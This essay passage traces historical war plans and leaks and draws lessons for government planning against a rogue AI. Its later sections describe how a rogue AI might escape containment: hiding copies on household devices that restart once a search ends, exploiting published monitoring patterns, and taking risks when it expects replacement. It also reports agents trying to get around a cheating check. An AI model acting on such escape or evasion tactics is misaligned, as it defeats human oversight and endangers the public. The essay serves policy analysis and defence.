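Even so, the denial worked. *America's Unguarded Frontier* (1935), a comment in the British weekly The Spectator, said that Roosevelt's "vehement disclaimer" had taken the sting out of the affair. Some newspapers made his letter sound sterner than it was. The Ashburton Guardian's *Publication Banned* (1935) reported that he had ordered the committee to stop publishing the testimony, when he had only threatened to vet future witnesses.

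There is little sign of lasting harm. Congress passed the air base bill that August, and the United States and Canada signed a trade agreement in November. Five years later, Britain leased the United States land for bases in Newfoundland, the Bahamas, Jamaica and Trinidad, all on Andrews's list. But Roosevelt had taken a considerable risk, because if somebody had leaked War Plan Red that spring, people in London and Ottawa would have worried about both the invasion plan and the false denial.

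### The Victory Program in the Chicago Tribune

On 4 December 1941 the Chicago Tribune, which opposed American entry into the war, printed much of the secret Victory Program under the headline "F.D.R.'s War Plans!" In July Roosevelt had asked the armed forces what the country would need to produce to defeat its likely enemies, and planners had worked backwards from an imagined war. They estimated that winning would take about ten million men, half of them overseas, and that the Army could not be ready for a full offensive against Germany before July 1943.

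The Tribune took an estimate of what a war would require and presented it as a decision to fight one. This was unfair, but readers had some reason to be suspicious. Roosevelt had promised not to send Americans to foreign wars, but by that autumn his navy was already fighting German submarines in the Atlantic.

Henry Stimson, by then secretary of war, explained the planning to reporters. He asked what they would think of a general staff that did not study every conceivable emergency, and said the government had never adopted the papers as its programme. He also attacked the patriotism of whoever had published them. His explanation was a good one, but nobody can tell whether it would have satisfied the public, because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two days later and ended the argument. The FBI looked for the source of the leak, but the government never charged anyone. Senator Burton Wheeler,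 who had opposed the war, later wrote that an Army Air Corps captain had brought him the document and that he had passed it to the Tribune's reporter.

Adolf Hitler cited the leaked plan on 11 December, when he declared war on the United States. He told the German parliament that Roosevelt had a plan to attack Germany in 1943 with all of America's resources. The plan was a convenient grievance, but almost certainly not why he went to war. He had been promising Japan his support before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and in the formal note that his foreign minister handed to the American chargé d'affaires, Germany complained about attacks on German ships but did not mention the plan.

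The leak might have done more harm by giving Germany useful information. The historian Thomas Fleming argued in *The Big Leak* (1987) that German staff officers learned from the newspaper that the Americans could not arrive until 1943. They proposed going on the defensive in Russia and seizing the Mediterranean before then, but Hitler overruled them. If Fleming is right, the United States escaped serious damage mainly because Hitler rejected good advice. But officers were already considering a defensive line in Russia because of the winter and the Soviet counter-attack, so it is hard to know how much the Tribune story influenced the proposal.

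### War Plan Red comes out of the archives

The government declassified War Plan Red in 1974, thirty-five years after the Joint Board had last discussed it. By then Britain and Canada had been American allies for a generation and had no reason to treat the plan as a threat, and journalists have mostly found it funny since.

Historians had more trouble with the plan, partly because it was secret for so long. Gleason points out that Stephen Roskill, in his 1968 history of the two navies, described the 1920s as a time of real antagonism but could not mention the plan. When it became public, it contradicted the accepted history of friendship, and many people found it easier to laugh at the planners than to revise that history.

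Only the 1913 disclosure clearly did lasting harm, mainly to the committee that made the plans. This is mildly encouraging for a government that wants to plan for something embarrassing. But Britain and Canada were friendly in 1935, and the plan was obsolete by 1974. The planners were lucky in 1941, and that leak is a better guide to what a hostile government might do with a current plan.

### A war against zombies

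Planners can avoid offending a real country by inventing an enemy. In 2011 junior officers training at US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of America's nuclear weapons, wrote CONPLAN 8888, "Counter-Zombie Dominance". It covered several kinds of zombie, including vegetarian zombies and zombie chickens. It followed the standard format for a military plan, with assumptions about the enemy, tasks for each force and phases from deterrence to the return of civil government.

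The writers insisted that their zombie plan "was not actually designed as a joke". Students elsewhere practised on imaginary wars in Tunisia or Nigeria, and the writers feared political trouble if the public mistook such an exercise for a real plan. They wanted a scenario so impossible that nobody could make that mistake. They also found that students enjoyed the zombie scenario and learned more from it.

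In May 2014 the magazine Foreign Policy reported on the plan. Newspapers around the world repeated the story, mostly with delight, and a spokeswoman for the command explained that it was a training tool and not a real plan. No government protested, as the officers had expected, but they had not entirely avoided publicity, because a zombie plan interested newspapers more than another exercise about Tunisia would have.

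An obviously fictional enemy is much safer than a false description of a real one. In 1935, Kilbourne's camouflage made the Canadian base look more sinister once people knew about it, because the disguise suggested there was something to hide. But officers can learn only how to put a plan together from planning against zombies. Strategic Command did not need to work out how a foreign government would react to its zombie plan or whether anyone could challenge it in court. A plan for a rogue AI has to deal with real companies, power stations and foreign ministries, so a fictional enemy would work for a training course but not for the plan itself.

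Many people regard rogue AI as fiction, but unlike with zombies, others think it could happen next year. Some readers may therefore laugh at a government plan for it, while others take the plan as proof that the danger is close.

### The companies' "day after" exercises

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). Curi wrote that they expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of rogue agents that escaped from a test, or a person misusing a model that anyone could buy.

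The exercises were mostly about politics. The companies' planners assumed that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly, but would find this hard because much of the economy now depended on building it and people could already download many capable models. The executives knew that Congress would not pass strict rules before a disaster. They wanted to educate its members now to influence the laws it would turn to afterwards.

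OpenAI gave much the same explanation as Stimson. Its spokesperson said teams discuss a range of possible scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's explanation was less convincing because Curi reported that many leading researchers and executives did think a major incident was inevitable, and that many insiders expected one within six to twelve months.

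Other outlets retold the story over the next four days, and the emphasis changed each time.

- Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, called the exercises "Pentagon-style" war games. Axios had mentioned the Pentagon to show that such planning is common. OpenAI's own description sounds more like a tabletop exercise, since it mentions teams talking and no opponent.
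- Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) put the inevitability in its headline.
- Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* moved the focus from angry voters to a runaway AI. It also noted that companies often rehearse emergencies, which the more alarming versions tended to leave out.
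- Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Giants Prepare for a "Catastrophic AI Event"*, described the companies as "quietly preparing" for a disaster that some of their executives thought inevitable.

Most of what these outlets emphasised was somewhere in the original. But a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that OpenAI was expecting a rogue AI and preparing to fight the public. A government whose plan became known in this way would have a few hours to explain it before people were relying on someone else's summary.

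The exercises may not have changed many minds. Wilkins cites a Wall Street Journal poll from late September in which 63% of American adults wanted an immediate pause in AI development. The companies had also been warning people for years. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* points out that the companies' founders signed the 2023 statement on extinction voluntarily and now seem baffled that the public believed them. Someone who has already heard a company warn that its product might end the world learns little from hearing that the company has held an exercise on that risk.

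Readers did learn whom the exercises were for. The companies seemed to be preparing to protect themselves, and people could reasonably resent that. A government plan for getting medicines to hospitals during a shutdown would give a different impression, even if the imagined disaster was the same. The players in RAND's exercise, who worried about public panic, would also have found it easier to decide what to tell people if the public had already seen such a plan.

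### Investors, customers and courts

A company that publishes a plan for losing control of its AI may appear to admit that its AI is dangerous. If its competitors say nothing, customers may think that its systems are riskier. Its planning could also be used against it in court. California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, and records of an exercise about a similar attack would help prove such a claim. But a company that never rehearsed for an obvious danger could look negligent, so its lawyers would not necessarily be right to advise silence.

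Banks have faced a similar problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write plans, often called living wills, for their own orderly collapse. Regulators publish part of each plan and keep the rest confidential. Customers do not rush to withdraw their savings when a plan is published, even though it describes how a famous bank might fail. Every large bank has to file one, so the existence of a plan is not evidence that the bank that wrote it is in trouble.

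The same rule could work for AI companies. If the law required every large developer to keep a loss-of-control plan and publish part of it, no company would look unusually dangerous for having one. The comparison is imperfect because people had already seen banks fail and knew that deposit insurance would protect most savers, while no similar insurance protects the public against a rogue AI.

Investors would probably care more about the government's plan than about the companies' plans. If officials might disconnect a data centre for several weeks, its lenders would want to know who would bear the loss. A plan that left out compensation could make lenders nervous and could also make a company slower to report an incident. These worries are easier to settle before a shutdown than during one.

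### Rival governments

A plan to stop a rogue AI abroad can look a lot like a plan to attack another country's computers. Gruetzemacher sets aside the geopolitical consequences, but they are serious. Software that could find and delete a rogue AI on a Chinese server could probably also delete a Chinese company's own models. A list of the power lines that feed foreign data centres would be as useful for sabotage as for containment.

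Published work also gives rivals reason to be suspicious. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to disable each other's projects, first with cyberattacks and possibly with physical attacks on data centres. A Chinese official who had read this would find it hard to believe that an American plan for disabling data centres was only about rogue AI, and American officials would have the same difficulty with a Chinese plan.

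Military exercises have caused this kind of alarm before. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some of its forces on alert, and historians still argue about how close Soviet leaders came to believing an attack was imminent. Those leaders had known for years that NATO held such exercises, so a rival's planning can be dangerous even when it is familiar.

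A government could reduce the danger by writing a plan that would be of little use for an attack. It could limit the measures to computers and power supplies on its own territory, and ask other governments to act against copies elsewhere. The response would be slower, and it would fail if another government refused. But a plan that depended on breaking into Chinese data centres would need to be secret, and if it leaked during a crisis, the United States could lose the Chinese help it would most need.

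### What a rogue AI could learn from the plan

War planners expected that the enemy might steal their plans, but a rogue AI might not need to. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which could include any plan a government has published, and many systems can also search the internet while they work.

Gruetzemacher argues that a known plan could be an advantage. If people have protected their infrastructure and can plainly carry out a shutdown, an AI system that calculates its chances of seizing power will find more ways to fail, and may not try. But the threat has to be credible, and a system might reasonably predict that no president would cut off the electricity while hospitals depended on it. Stockpiles and backup supplies would therefore strengthen the deterrent too. Deterrence doesn't apply to accidents, in which no system is calculating its chances.

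Deterrence also assumes that the system has something to lose by acting. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system which expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks. If it will be switched off whether it rebels or not, the threat of a shutdown gives it no reason to hold back. Developers could perhaps weaken this motive by promising to store old models instead of deleting them, but the system would have to believe the promise and care about being stored.

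The opposite worry is that a published plan would help a rogue AI prepare. Gruetzemacher expects the most dangerous systems to anticipate containment and take countermeasures. In one example, before it is contained, a system hides pieces of itself on ordinary household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that the emergency is over and networks are reopening, the program reassembles and restarts the system. If the government had published its test for ending a search, the system could set the program to wait until that test was met.

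The July attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about which effect is stronger. A paper had led the agents to expect a check on cheating, apparently wrongly, and they tried to get around the check instead of giving up. But the worst they could expect from the scorer was a failing mark, and a system that expected a worldwide shutdown might behave differently. The case does show that a publicly described safeguard can become a target, and that an AI system may act on a false belief about it.

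Some safeguards lose little when people describe them. If operators can turn off a power station only by hand, knowing about the switch doesn't help a rogue AI control the station through a network. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century, designing ciphers to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything except the key. But a monitoring program that looks for a particular pattern of payments may become useless once a rogue AI knows the pattern. A government that wanted to deter a rogue AI without helping it would therefore publicise its manual switches and keep its monitoring methods secret.

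### Secrecy, partial publication and joint planning

A secret plan causes no alarm until somebody leaks it, but a plan for a rogue AI would be unusually hard to keep secret. A few dozen officers could write War Plan Red and lock it in a safe. But an AI shutdown would need people at cloud companies, electricity suppliers, hospitals and foreign governments to carry it out, and they can't practise a plan they have never seen. Many officials now use AI systems to draft and search their documents, so a government would also need to keep the plan away from those systems.

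Partial publication avoids some of these problems. The table suggests how a government might divide the plan.

| Part of the plan | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a shutdown, under which law and for how long | Everyone | The public can object before an emergency |
| How hospitals and food suppliers will cope | Everyone | They need to prepare, and it makes a shutdown more credible |
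| A promise to act only on home territory | Everyone, especially rivals | It makes the plan look less like an attack |
| Night telephone numbers and technical steps | The people who will use them | Strangers could misuse them |
| The signs that monitors look for | Very few people | A rogue AI could avoid them |
| The test for ending a search | Very few people | A hidden copy could wait for it |

The drawback is that a rival government may suspect the secret part contains the attack on foreign data centres that the public part rules out, and there is no simple way to prove that it doesn't. Publishing a truthful summary still has an advantage over Roosevelt's denial, because a later leak would mostly confirm the summary.

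Joint planning would do the most to reassure a rival, since officials who helped write a plan are less likely to mistake it for a threat. Gruetzemacher suggests that countries negotiate in advance how they would shut down AI systems simultaneously and separate their networks. Enemies have cooperated before without much trust and without revealing many secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, and in 1988 they agreed to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles.

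Planning an AI shutdown together would reveal more, because each side would learn which of the other's data centres mattered most and how quickly it could turn them off. A government might fake an emergency to get a rival to shut down the rival's most valuable computers, and a rogue AI might forge the request. Both sides would want a way to check that a request was genuine, and evidence that the country making it had shut down its own systems first. They could start with much smaller steps, such as a phone line that someone answers at night and advance warning of large exercises.

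## How old plans were reused for other emergencies

Britain, the enemy in War Plan Red, became the United States' most important ally in World War II. From January to March 1941, American and British officers met in Washington to plan how to defeat Germany if the United States entered the war. Their agreement became the basis of Rainbow 5, the plan that went into effect when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

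Defenders of planning for unlikely wars argue that the work can help in an emergency nobody foresaw. American planners reused some of what they had learned from the colour plans, though less than popular accounts claim. The Army may also have reused a plan for putting down a revolution to drive unarmed veterans out of Washington.

### From Red-Orange to the Rainbow plans

In Red-Orange, an imaginary war against Britain and Japan together, American planners had to decide which ocean mattered more, because the Navy was too weak to attack in both. The Army's version, which its chief of staff approved in June 1930, recommended seeking a decisive victory in the Atlantic while holding on in the Pacific with minimal forces. Morton explains that Britain was the stronger enemy and that the most important parts of the United States were in the north-east. The planners accepted that the country would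 suffer humiliating defeats in the Pacific and almost certainly lose its distant possessions there. But they hoped that after beating Britain, the United States would have such large forces that Japan would negotiate rather than fight on alone.

The United States followed a strategy close to Red-Orange in the Second World War, with Germany in Britain's place. But work on Red-Orange had almost stopped by 1935. In November 1938, soon after Britain and France had let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, the Joint Board asked its planning committee what to do if Germany and Italy threatened the Americas while Japan expanded in Asia. The committee took more than five months to produce a report, which the board called "a monument". The report recommended defending in the Pacific and protecting the Panama Canal and the Caribbean first, an argument Morton finds "reminiscent of RED-ORANGE planning".

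The committee also looked again at a war with Japan alone. According to *Europe Versus the Pacific*, a chapter of the Army's official history, the committee warned that Japan might begin by trying "to damage major fleet units without warning" or to block the fleet in Pearl Harbor. American forces would then have to fight their way back across the ocean in a series of landings. The committee compared four routes and preferred to combine two, one through Midway and the other through the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands.

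The board then ordered the five Rainbow plans.

| Plan | Major allies | Main American effort | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow 1 | None | Defend the Americas as far south as the bulge of Brazil | Complete by August 1939 |
| Rainbow 2 | Britain and France | Fight Japan in the western Pacific | Abandoned in mid-1941 |
| Rainbow 3 | None | Fight Japan in the western Pacific | Abandoned in mid-1941 |
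| Rainbow 4 | None | Defend all of the Americas | Complete by the end of May 1940 |
| Rainbow 5 | Britain and France | Send forces to Europe or Africa to defeat Germany and Italy | In effect from December 1941 |

The planners expected to need Rainbow 2. Maurice Matloff and Edwin Snell report in *The War Plans*, another chapter of the official history, that the planners argued for studying it whether or not the country intended such a war, because smaller US steps might lead to one. By 20 May 1940 the Army was on its sixth draft of the plan. But Germany was then overrunning France, so the planners turned to Rainbow 4, which had been at the bottom of their list a month earlier, and finished it in a few weeks. They had also begun Rainbow 5 that May, but the fall of France made that work obsolete almost at once. According to StrategyPage, the services dropped Rainbow 2 and 3 in mid-1941 because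 neither situation seemed likely any longer.

The planners were therefore poor at predicting which plan they would need. But they had defined all five situations in advance, so they could change course quickly when the war surprised them.

### Plan Dog and Rainbow 5

In November 1940 Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, set out four choices for the United States in a memorandum:

- A. Defend the Americas and stay secure in both oceans.
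- B. Attack Japan with British and Dutch help, and defend in the Atlantic.
- C. Send as much help as possible to allies in both Europe and the Far East.
- D. Prepare to attack in the Atlantic as Britain's ally, and defend in the Pacific.

Stark recommended option D if the country went to war, and option A until then. D was "Dog" in the military alphabet, so the memorandum became known as Plan Dog.

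His main argument was that American security depended on Britain's survival. "If Britain wins decisively against Germany we could win everywhere", he wrote, but if Britain lost, the United States might not win anywhere. He doubted that Britain could defeat Germany by blockade and bombing, so he thought American soldiers would probably have to fight in Europe or Africa. He admitted that this would leave Japan free to expand.

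Morton thinks Plan Dog may be the most important document in the development of American strategy for the war. It was a remarkable thing for Admiral Stark to write, because the Navy had insisted for decades on an offensive in the Pacific. The Army needed little persuading. General Marshall had asked his staff in June whether they were now forced into "purely defensive action in the Pacific". Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, was delighted and told his staff not to use arguments that conflicted with Stark's.

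President Roosevelt avoided committing himself. At a meeting on 16 January 1941, he said there was "one chance in five" that Germany and Japan would act against the United States at the same time. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, and Germany declared war four days later.

The talks with the British began on 29 January. Both sides agreed to defeat Germany first, but they quarrelled over Singapore, which the British wanted American ships to help defend. The American officers thought this would be "a strategic error of incalculable magnitude" and refused. Army and Navy planners then finished Rainbow 5 in about a month, copying much of the agreement almost word for word. Roosevelt read both documents but approved neither. Marshall decided that the Army could go ahead, since the president had not rejected the plan.

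### What the planners inherited

Rainbow 5 came directly from the talks with Britain, so the colour plans influenced it only indirectly, if at all. Commanders carried out only one part of a colour plan more or less as written, the retreat to Bataan under WPO-3. The Navy's later campaign also drew heavily on Orange. Edward Miller argues in his history *War Plan Orange* (1991) that the Pacific war broadly followed the plan's main stages: Japan's early conquests, an American advance through the islands, and finally a blockade and bombardment of Japan.

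War Plan Orange is the best example of a colour plan proving useful, but it does little to support the case for planning implausible wars, because officers had always thought war with Japan quite likely. Matloff and Snell write in *The War Plans* that strategy for a Pacific war was the only part of American planning with "a long, continuous history".

The detailed tables went out of date fastest. Each time the planners revised the joint Orange plan, commanders from Washington to Manila had to revise their own, including their schedules for mobilising and assembling troops. In 1941, the planners estimating how many men the country would need could not use the much smaller figure in the Red plan.

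Ideas about geography lasted much longer. The Navy had rejected Stanley Embick's proposal to defend only the line from Alaska through Hawaii to Panama, but the line appeared in Rainbow 1 in 1939 and by mid-1941 was the basis of American strategy in the Pacific. His proposal suited a war in which the main enemy was in Europe.

Embick was also the senior Army officer in the 1941 talks with the British, and he could remember his own argument without consulting an old file, so it is hard to tell what planners took from documents and what they remembered. The Army War College also contributed people and ideas. Malin Craig, a former commandant who became chief of staff in 1935, pressed its students to prepare plans that later influenced Rainbow, according to American Diplomacy's *Rainbow War Plans That Worked* (2005).

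Later planners may have learned from Red-Orange how to think about fighting two enemies at once. Morton calls the experience "immensely useful" for the plans of the Second World War, but his evidence is mostly that the arguments look alike. Anyone facing two enemies might decide to deal with the stronger one first, without knowing of the earlier plan. The aims also differed, since Stark wanted to concentrate on the Atlantic to save Britain, while the Red-Orange planners wanted to defeat it. All the colour plans also assumed that the United States would fight alone, which planners had to stop assuming before they could write Rainbow 5. Red-Orange probably made the Army readier to accept a defensive war in the Pacific, but nobody can say by how much.

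The claim that Red itself shaped the Atlantic war is weaker. The best evidence for it is that in 1940 Britain granted the United States bases in all four of the island colonies that marines would have seized under Red, as part of a deal that gave Britain fifty old destroyers. But anybody who wanted to protect the Panama Canal and the east coast would have chosen these islands. Rainbow 4, which the planners had finished that spring, already provided for American forces to occupy British and French bases in the western Atlantic. Stark's strategy also depended on the Royal Navy, which Red would have sent most of the American fleet to fight.

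### Iceland

American marines reached Iceland on 7 July 1941, five months before Pearl Harbor, to begin relieving the British garrison. We Are The Mighty's *These were America's colorful plans for war* attributes the move to a colour plan, War Plan Indigo, and says parts of it went into effect early in the war. Defense Media Network says a speech by Roosevelt in September activated "Indigo 3". From these accounts, readers could easily assume that the Army had kept a plan for Iceland on file for years.

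The official histories give a different account, in which Rainbow 1 covered Greenland but left out Iceland. Fairchild's *Decision to Land United States Forces in Iceland, 1941* explains that the United States promised in talks with Britain that, if it entered the war, it would take over Iceland's defence. On 7 May 1941 Army planners ranked 17 places they wanted to survey and put Iceland sixteenth. Roosevelt decided in early June to send troops anyway. The head of the War Plans Division opposed the move, according to *Planning the Iceland Operation*, another official history. Planners were still drafting a timetable for the operation, code-named Indigo, in mid-June.

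The planners knew so little about Iceland that they had to start from the president's decision and work backwards. They based the size of the force on the British garrison, which they overestimated. Two officers sent from Washington spent 30 hours on the island and wrote a 19-page report on 35 topics, most of them covered superficially. At low tide, the water beside the piers at Reykjavik was about 16 feet deep, but the available ships needed at least 25 feet. The War Department thought it would need 3,128 extra huts, but its general in London had arranged for 1,336.

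The marines sent to Iceland had set out under another plan. On 22 May Roosevelt ordered the services to be ready within thirty days to occupy the Azores, a group of Portuguese islands, before Germany could, and a week later the Joint Board approved a plan for this called Gray. The danger soon seemed to pass, but a regiment of marines was already on its way from San Diego through the Panama Canal, and it went to Iceland instead. Marines were also convenient because they were volunteers, while the law kept the Army's conscripts and reservists from serving outside the Western Hemisphere. *Outpost in the North Atlantic*, a Marine Corps history, adds that support for conscription was wavering in Congress.

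A colour plan helped with the occupation of Iceland, but it was only about two weeks old and had been written for a different place.

### War Plan White and the Bonus Army

War Plan White was for disorder inside the United States. It grew out of the fear of communism that followed the Russian Revolution. That fear was already affecting how the Army treated strikers. In October 1919, during a national steel strike, strikers in Gary, Indiana, fought with strikebreakers, and the governor asked for federal troops. General Leonard Wood arrived and declared a form of martial law. Clayton Laurie and Ronald Cole call this "technically illegal" in the Army's official history, *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1877-1945* (1997).

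Wood said the soldiers were there only to keep order. But he was also seeking the Republican presidential nomination on an anti-radical platform, and Army investigators were reporting that the strike was a Bolshevik plot. An independent investigation concluded that the strike's leaders had shut radicals out. Many strikers had welcomed the troops as a neutral force, but they changed their minds when soldiers broke up picket lines and supported warrantless raids on homes. The last units stayed for about three months, though there were no more serious riots.

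In the same month, the Army's intelligence chief, Marlborough Churchill, warned the War Plans Division that communists might rebel, and planners began drafting White that winter. In May 1920 the secretary of war extended it to any domestic insurrection. Regional commanders wrote local versions but had no good way to judge the danger, so they relied on the intelligence staff. One intelligence report counted about 322,000 "Red" radicals, 915,000 socialists and nearly 2.5 million "unorganized Negroes". Nobody knows where these figures came from, and the report treated people's opinions or race as evidence that they were dangerous. Other parts of White, such as arrangements for getting food into cities if the railways stopped, were harmless and would have helped in many emergencies.

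In the summer of 1932, thousands of First World War veterans, known as the Bonus Army, camped in Washington to demand immediate payment of a bonus that Congress had promised them for 1945. On 28 July police fatally shot two of them during an eviction, and President Herbert Hoover called in the Army. The secretary of war told Douglas MacArthur, the Army chief of staff, to "surround the affected area and clear it without delay" but to "use all humanity", according to American Heritage's *When the Army Fought Against Veterans in Washington* (2007).

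MacArthur's troops drove the veterans out with tear gas and pursued them across the river. By midnight the veterans' main camp had burned down. Kamps, a curator at the National Archives, says in *The 1932 Bonus Army* that MacArthur disobeyed the president's direct orders. EBSCO's article on the march is more cautious, because it is unclear exactly what the secretary of war told MacArthur to do.

The evidence that the Army was following War Plan White is weaker than popular accounts suggest. We Are The Mighty says that "portions" of the plan went into action but does not identify them. EBSCO mentions that MacArthur used troops the Army had already prepared. They could have been prepared under an old plan, but the Army had also had two months to get ready while the demonstrators gathered. The secretary's order, as quoted in American Heritage, does not mention a plan. White probably influenced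 the preparations, but these accounts do not prove that MacArthur carried it out.

The fear behind White certainly influenced MacArthur, who later wrote that the veterans' movement was "more dangerous than an effort to secure funds". His own intelligence staff had told him in June that only three of the movement's 26 leaders were communists, according to PBS, and several commanders reported that most of the men seemed strongly opposed to communism. He had good information that the veterans were not the enemy White described, but he used force against them anyway. The Army later developed White into Garden Plot, its general plan for civil disturbances.

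### When a part can be reused

A part of a plan is most likely to be useful again if it depends on something that both emergencies share. The distance from Hawaii to Japan was the same whether or not Germany was in the war, so planners could keep using what they knew about crossing the Pacific. They had hardly studied Iceland, so they had little to reuse there. In 2020, much of what Britain's influenza strategy covered also mattered in a coronavirus pandemic, but its central assumption did not fit.

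To reuse part of an old plan, people also have to know that it exists and be free to use it. The marines bound for the Azores were useful because they were already at sea and were no longer needed there. If Roosevelt had still needed them in the Azores, someone would have had to choose between the islands. When two emergencies happen at once, planners may count on the same ships, generators or engineers for both.

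The power to use force doesn't have to fit a new emergency so closely to be reused. Soldiers who are ready to clear revolutionaries from a street can clear veterans from it just as easily, even if every assumption in the plan is wrong, so the main problem with this kind of power is preventing its reuse.

### What a rogue AI plan could do in other emergencies

RAND's players counted isolating suspect data centres as a no-regret measure, meaning one worth taking no matter who had attacked. Isolation can help against almost any attacker, but if the alarm is false, it cuts off customers needlessly. Preparing to isolate a data centre is much closer to a true no-regret measure, because the preparation does little harm if it is never needed.

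The table applies the same test to several parts of a rogue AI plan, most of which RAND's players requested.

| Part of the plan | Criminal cyberattack | Storm that cuts off electricity | Hostile state's AI attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup systems for hospitals, food and payments | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Communications that don't depend on public networks | Useful | Useful if they have their own power | Useful |
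| A list of what operators can switch off separately, and whom to call | Useful | Useful for deciding who keeps power | Useful |
| Experts who can analyse an AI system within hours | Useful if the criminals used AI | No use | Useful |
| A direct line to Chinese officials | Useful if the attackers are in China | No use | Useful for preventing a wider war |
| Software that hunts for copies of an AI system | Little use | No use | Possibly useful, but other governments might see it as an attack |

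Backup systems are useful in every type of emergency compared here. All four groups of players wanted a way to move finance, food supply and health care onto backups if the main systems were beyond repair. They also wanted to shut down dangerous machines selectively, which would need help from the companies that make and run them. Many of those companies are abroad, so a government that had arranged for their help against a rogue AI could also reach them after an ordinary hack.

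In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives a broader reason to invest in such measures. He expects AI accidents to become common, because companies are adding unpredictable systems to networks that are already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called such failures "normal accidents". If Jackson is right, a country that recovers quickly could eventually gain more from AI than one that developed it first but kept suffering expensive breakdowns. His four scenarios assume large benefits from AI and vary only the harm, so they can't show how much resilience would save, but they do show that it could be worth paying for even if no catastrophe occurs.

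A serious objection to defending a rogue AI plan in this way is that if backup generators are useful in a storm, a government can justify them by planning for storms, without imagining a rogue AI. The best reply is that an unusual scenario can reveal a need that ordinary ones do not. Planning for Orange alone would not have made anyone choose between two oceans, as Red-Orange did. Planning for a storm might produce generators that engineers control over the internet, which would work in bad weather but be dangerous if an AI system had taken over the network. One group of RAND's players worried about a problem of this kind, compromised telephone networks.

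### How a government could misuse the plan

The power to disconnect networks is much easier to turn against political opponents than a backup generator is, and governments have already misused it. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. That August BART, the San Francisco area's rail agency, switched off mobile phone service in some of its stations to disrupt a demonstration about a police shooting.

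Orders to halt an AI model could also restrict lawful speech, because people use these models to write, translate and find information. A government might claim that a model that criticised it was out of control. A broad legal definition, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would make this easier. Officials could also time a genuine safety order to do the most damage to an opponent's election campaign.

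Competitors might also misuse the plan by exaggerating a fault in a rival's model to get the government to suspend it. By Anthropic's account, a finding by Amazon's researchers led to the Commerce Department's restrictions in June 2026. Amazon sells its own AI models, though it is also a major investor in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that its researchers exaggerated, but officials will often have to rely on reports from companies with something to gain. Officials should have an independent agency repeat the test behind such a report, even if they suspend the model while they wait.

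Monitoring for a rogue AI could turn into monitoring people. A system that looked for unusual payments and rented computers might also reveal who was funding a protest group. Something similar happened under War Plan White, when officers who were supposed to look for an insurrection ended up counting socialists and Black Americans. An AI plan should therefore limit monitoring to what computer systems do and require officials to delete information about people unconnected to an incident.

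Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways to limit emergency powers. A 2011 cybersecurity bill in the US Senate explicitly denied the president the power to shut down the internet. After the BART incident, California required officials to get a court order before most interruptions of phone service, with an exception for extreme emergencies. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested requiring a legislature to renew emergency powers every few months by increasingly large majorities, so that a small opposition could eventually end them. Britain's thirty-day limit on emergency regulations is simpler, but ministers can make new ones when the old ones lapse.

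California's approach would suit an AI emergency best, because officials could act first if lives were in danger but would then have to convince a judge. Ackerman's rule would be useful in an emergency that lasted months, but a two-day shutdown could swing an election before any legislature had to vote on renewing it.

RAND's players raised concerns about civil rights in two of the exercises, when they discussed putting shutdown switches in large numbers of connected products. Some suggested physical switches built into the machines. These would help if an AI system had taken over the software, and if each had to be pressed by hand, it would be harder for one official to turn off thousands of machines at once. But pressing them by hand would also be slower, and so less useful against a system that was spreading quickly.

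Limits also need penalties. The order to MacArthur had restrictions, but Kamps notes that MacArthur suffered no obvious consequences for what he did. A law on AI emergencies could make officials personally liable for knowingly exceeding an order. It could also compensate companies and users for a shutdown that a court later found unjustified.

Lawmakers could also forbid officials to use a power created for rogue AI for any other purpose without new permission. But this would sometimes prevent helpful improvisation, such as the Commerce Department's quick use of export controls in June 2026. Letting officials act for two or three days before they had to ask for permission would keep most of that speed.

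## How to choose which unlikely events deserve a plan

Even a plan with strict limits on official powers takes money and skilled people to maintain. No government could afford one for every disaster somebody fears, including solar storms, supervolcanoes and engineered diseases. For most of the time that American officers were planning to invade Canada, Britain went to the other extreme and told its armed forces to assume no major war was coming.

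### Britain's Ten Year Rule

On 15 August 1919, nine months after the armistice, the War Cabinet told the services to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would not fight "any great war during the next ten years". *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* (Peden, 2009) says the purpose was to help the chancellor of the exchequer balance his budget. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that month that he had to pay pensions and the interest on the national debt, did not want to cut education, and could make large savings only on armaments (quoted in Engelsberg Ideas, *The fourth arm of defence*).

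In 1928 Winston Churchill, by then chancellor, persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet, to renew daily the assumption that Britain would fight no major war for ten years. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could rule out war for the next ten years. *Introductory*, the opening chapter of the official history of British war production, notes that the committee was supposed to review the assumption every year. The cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai.

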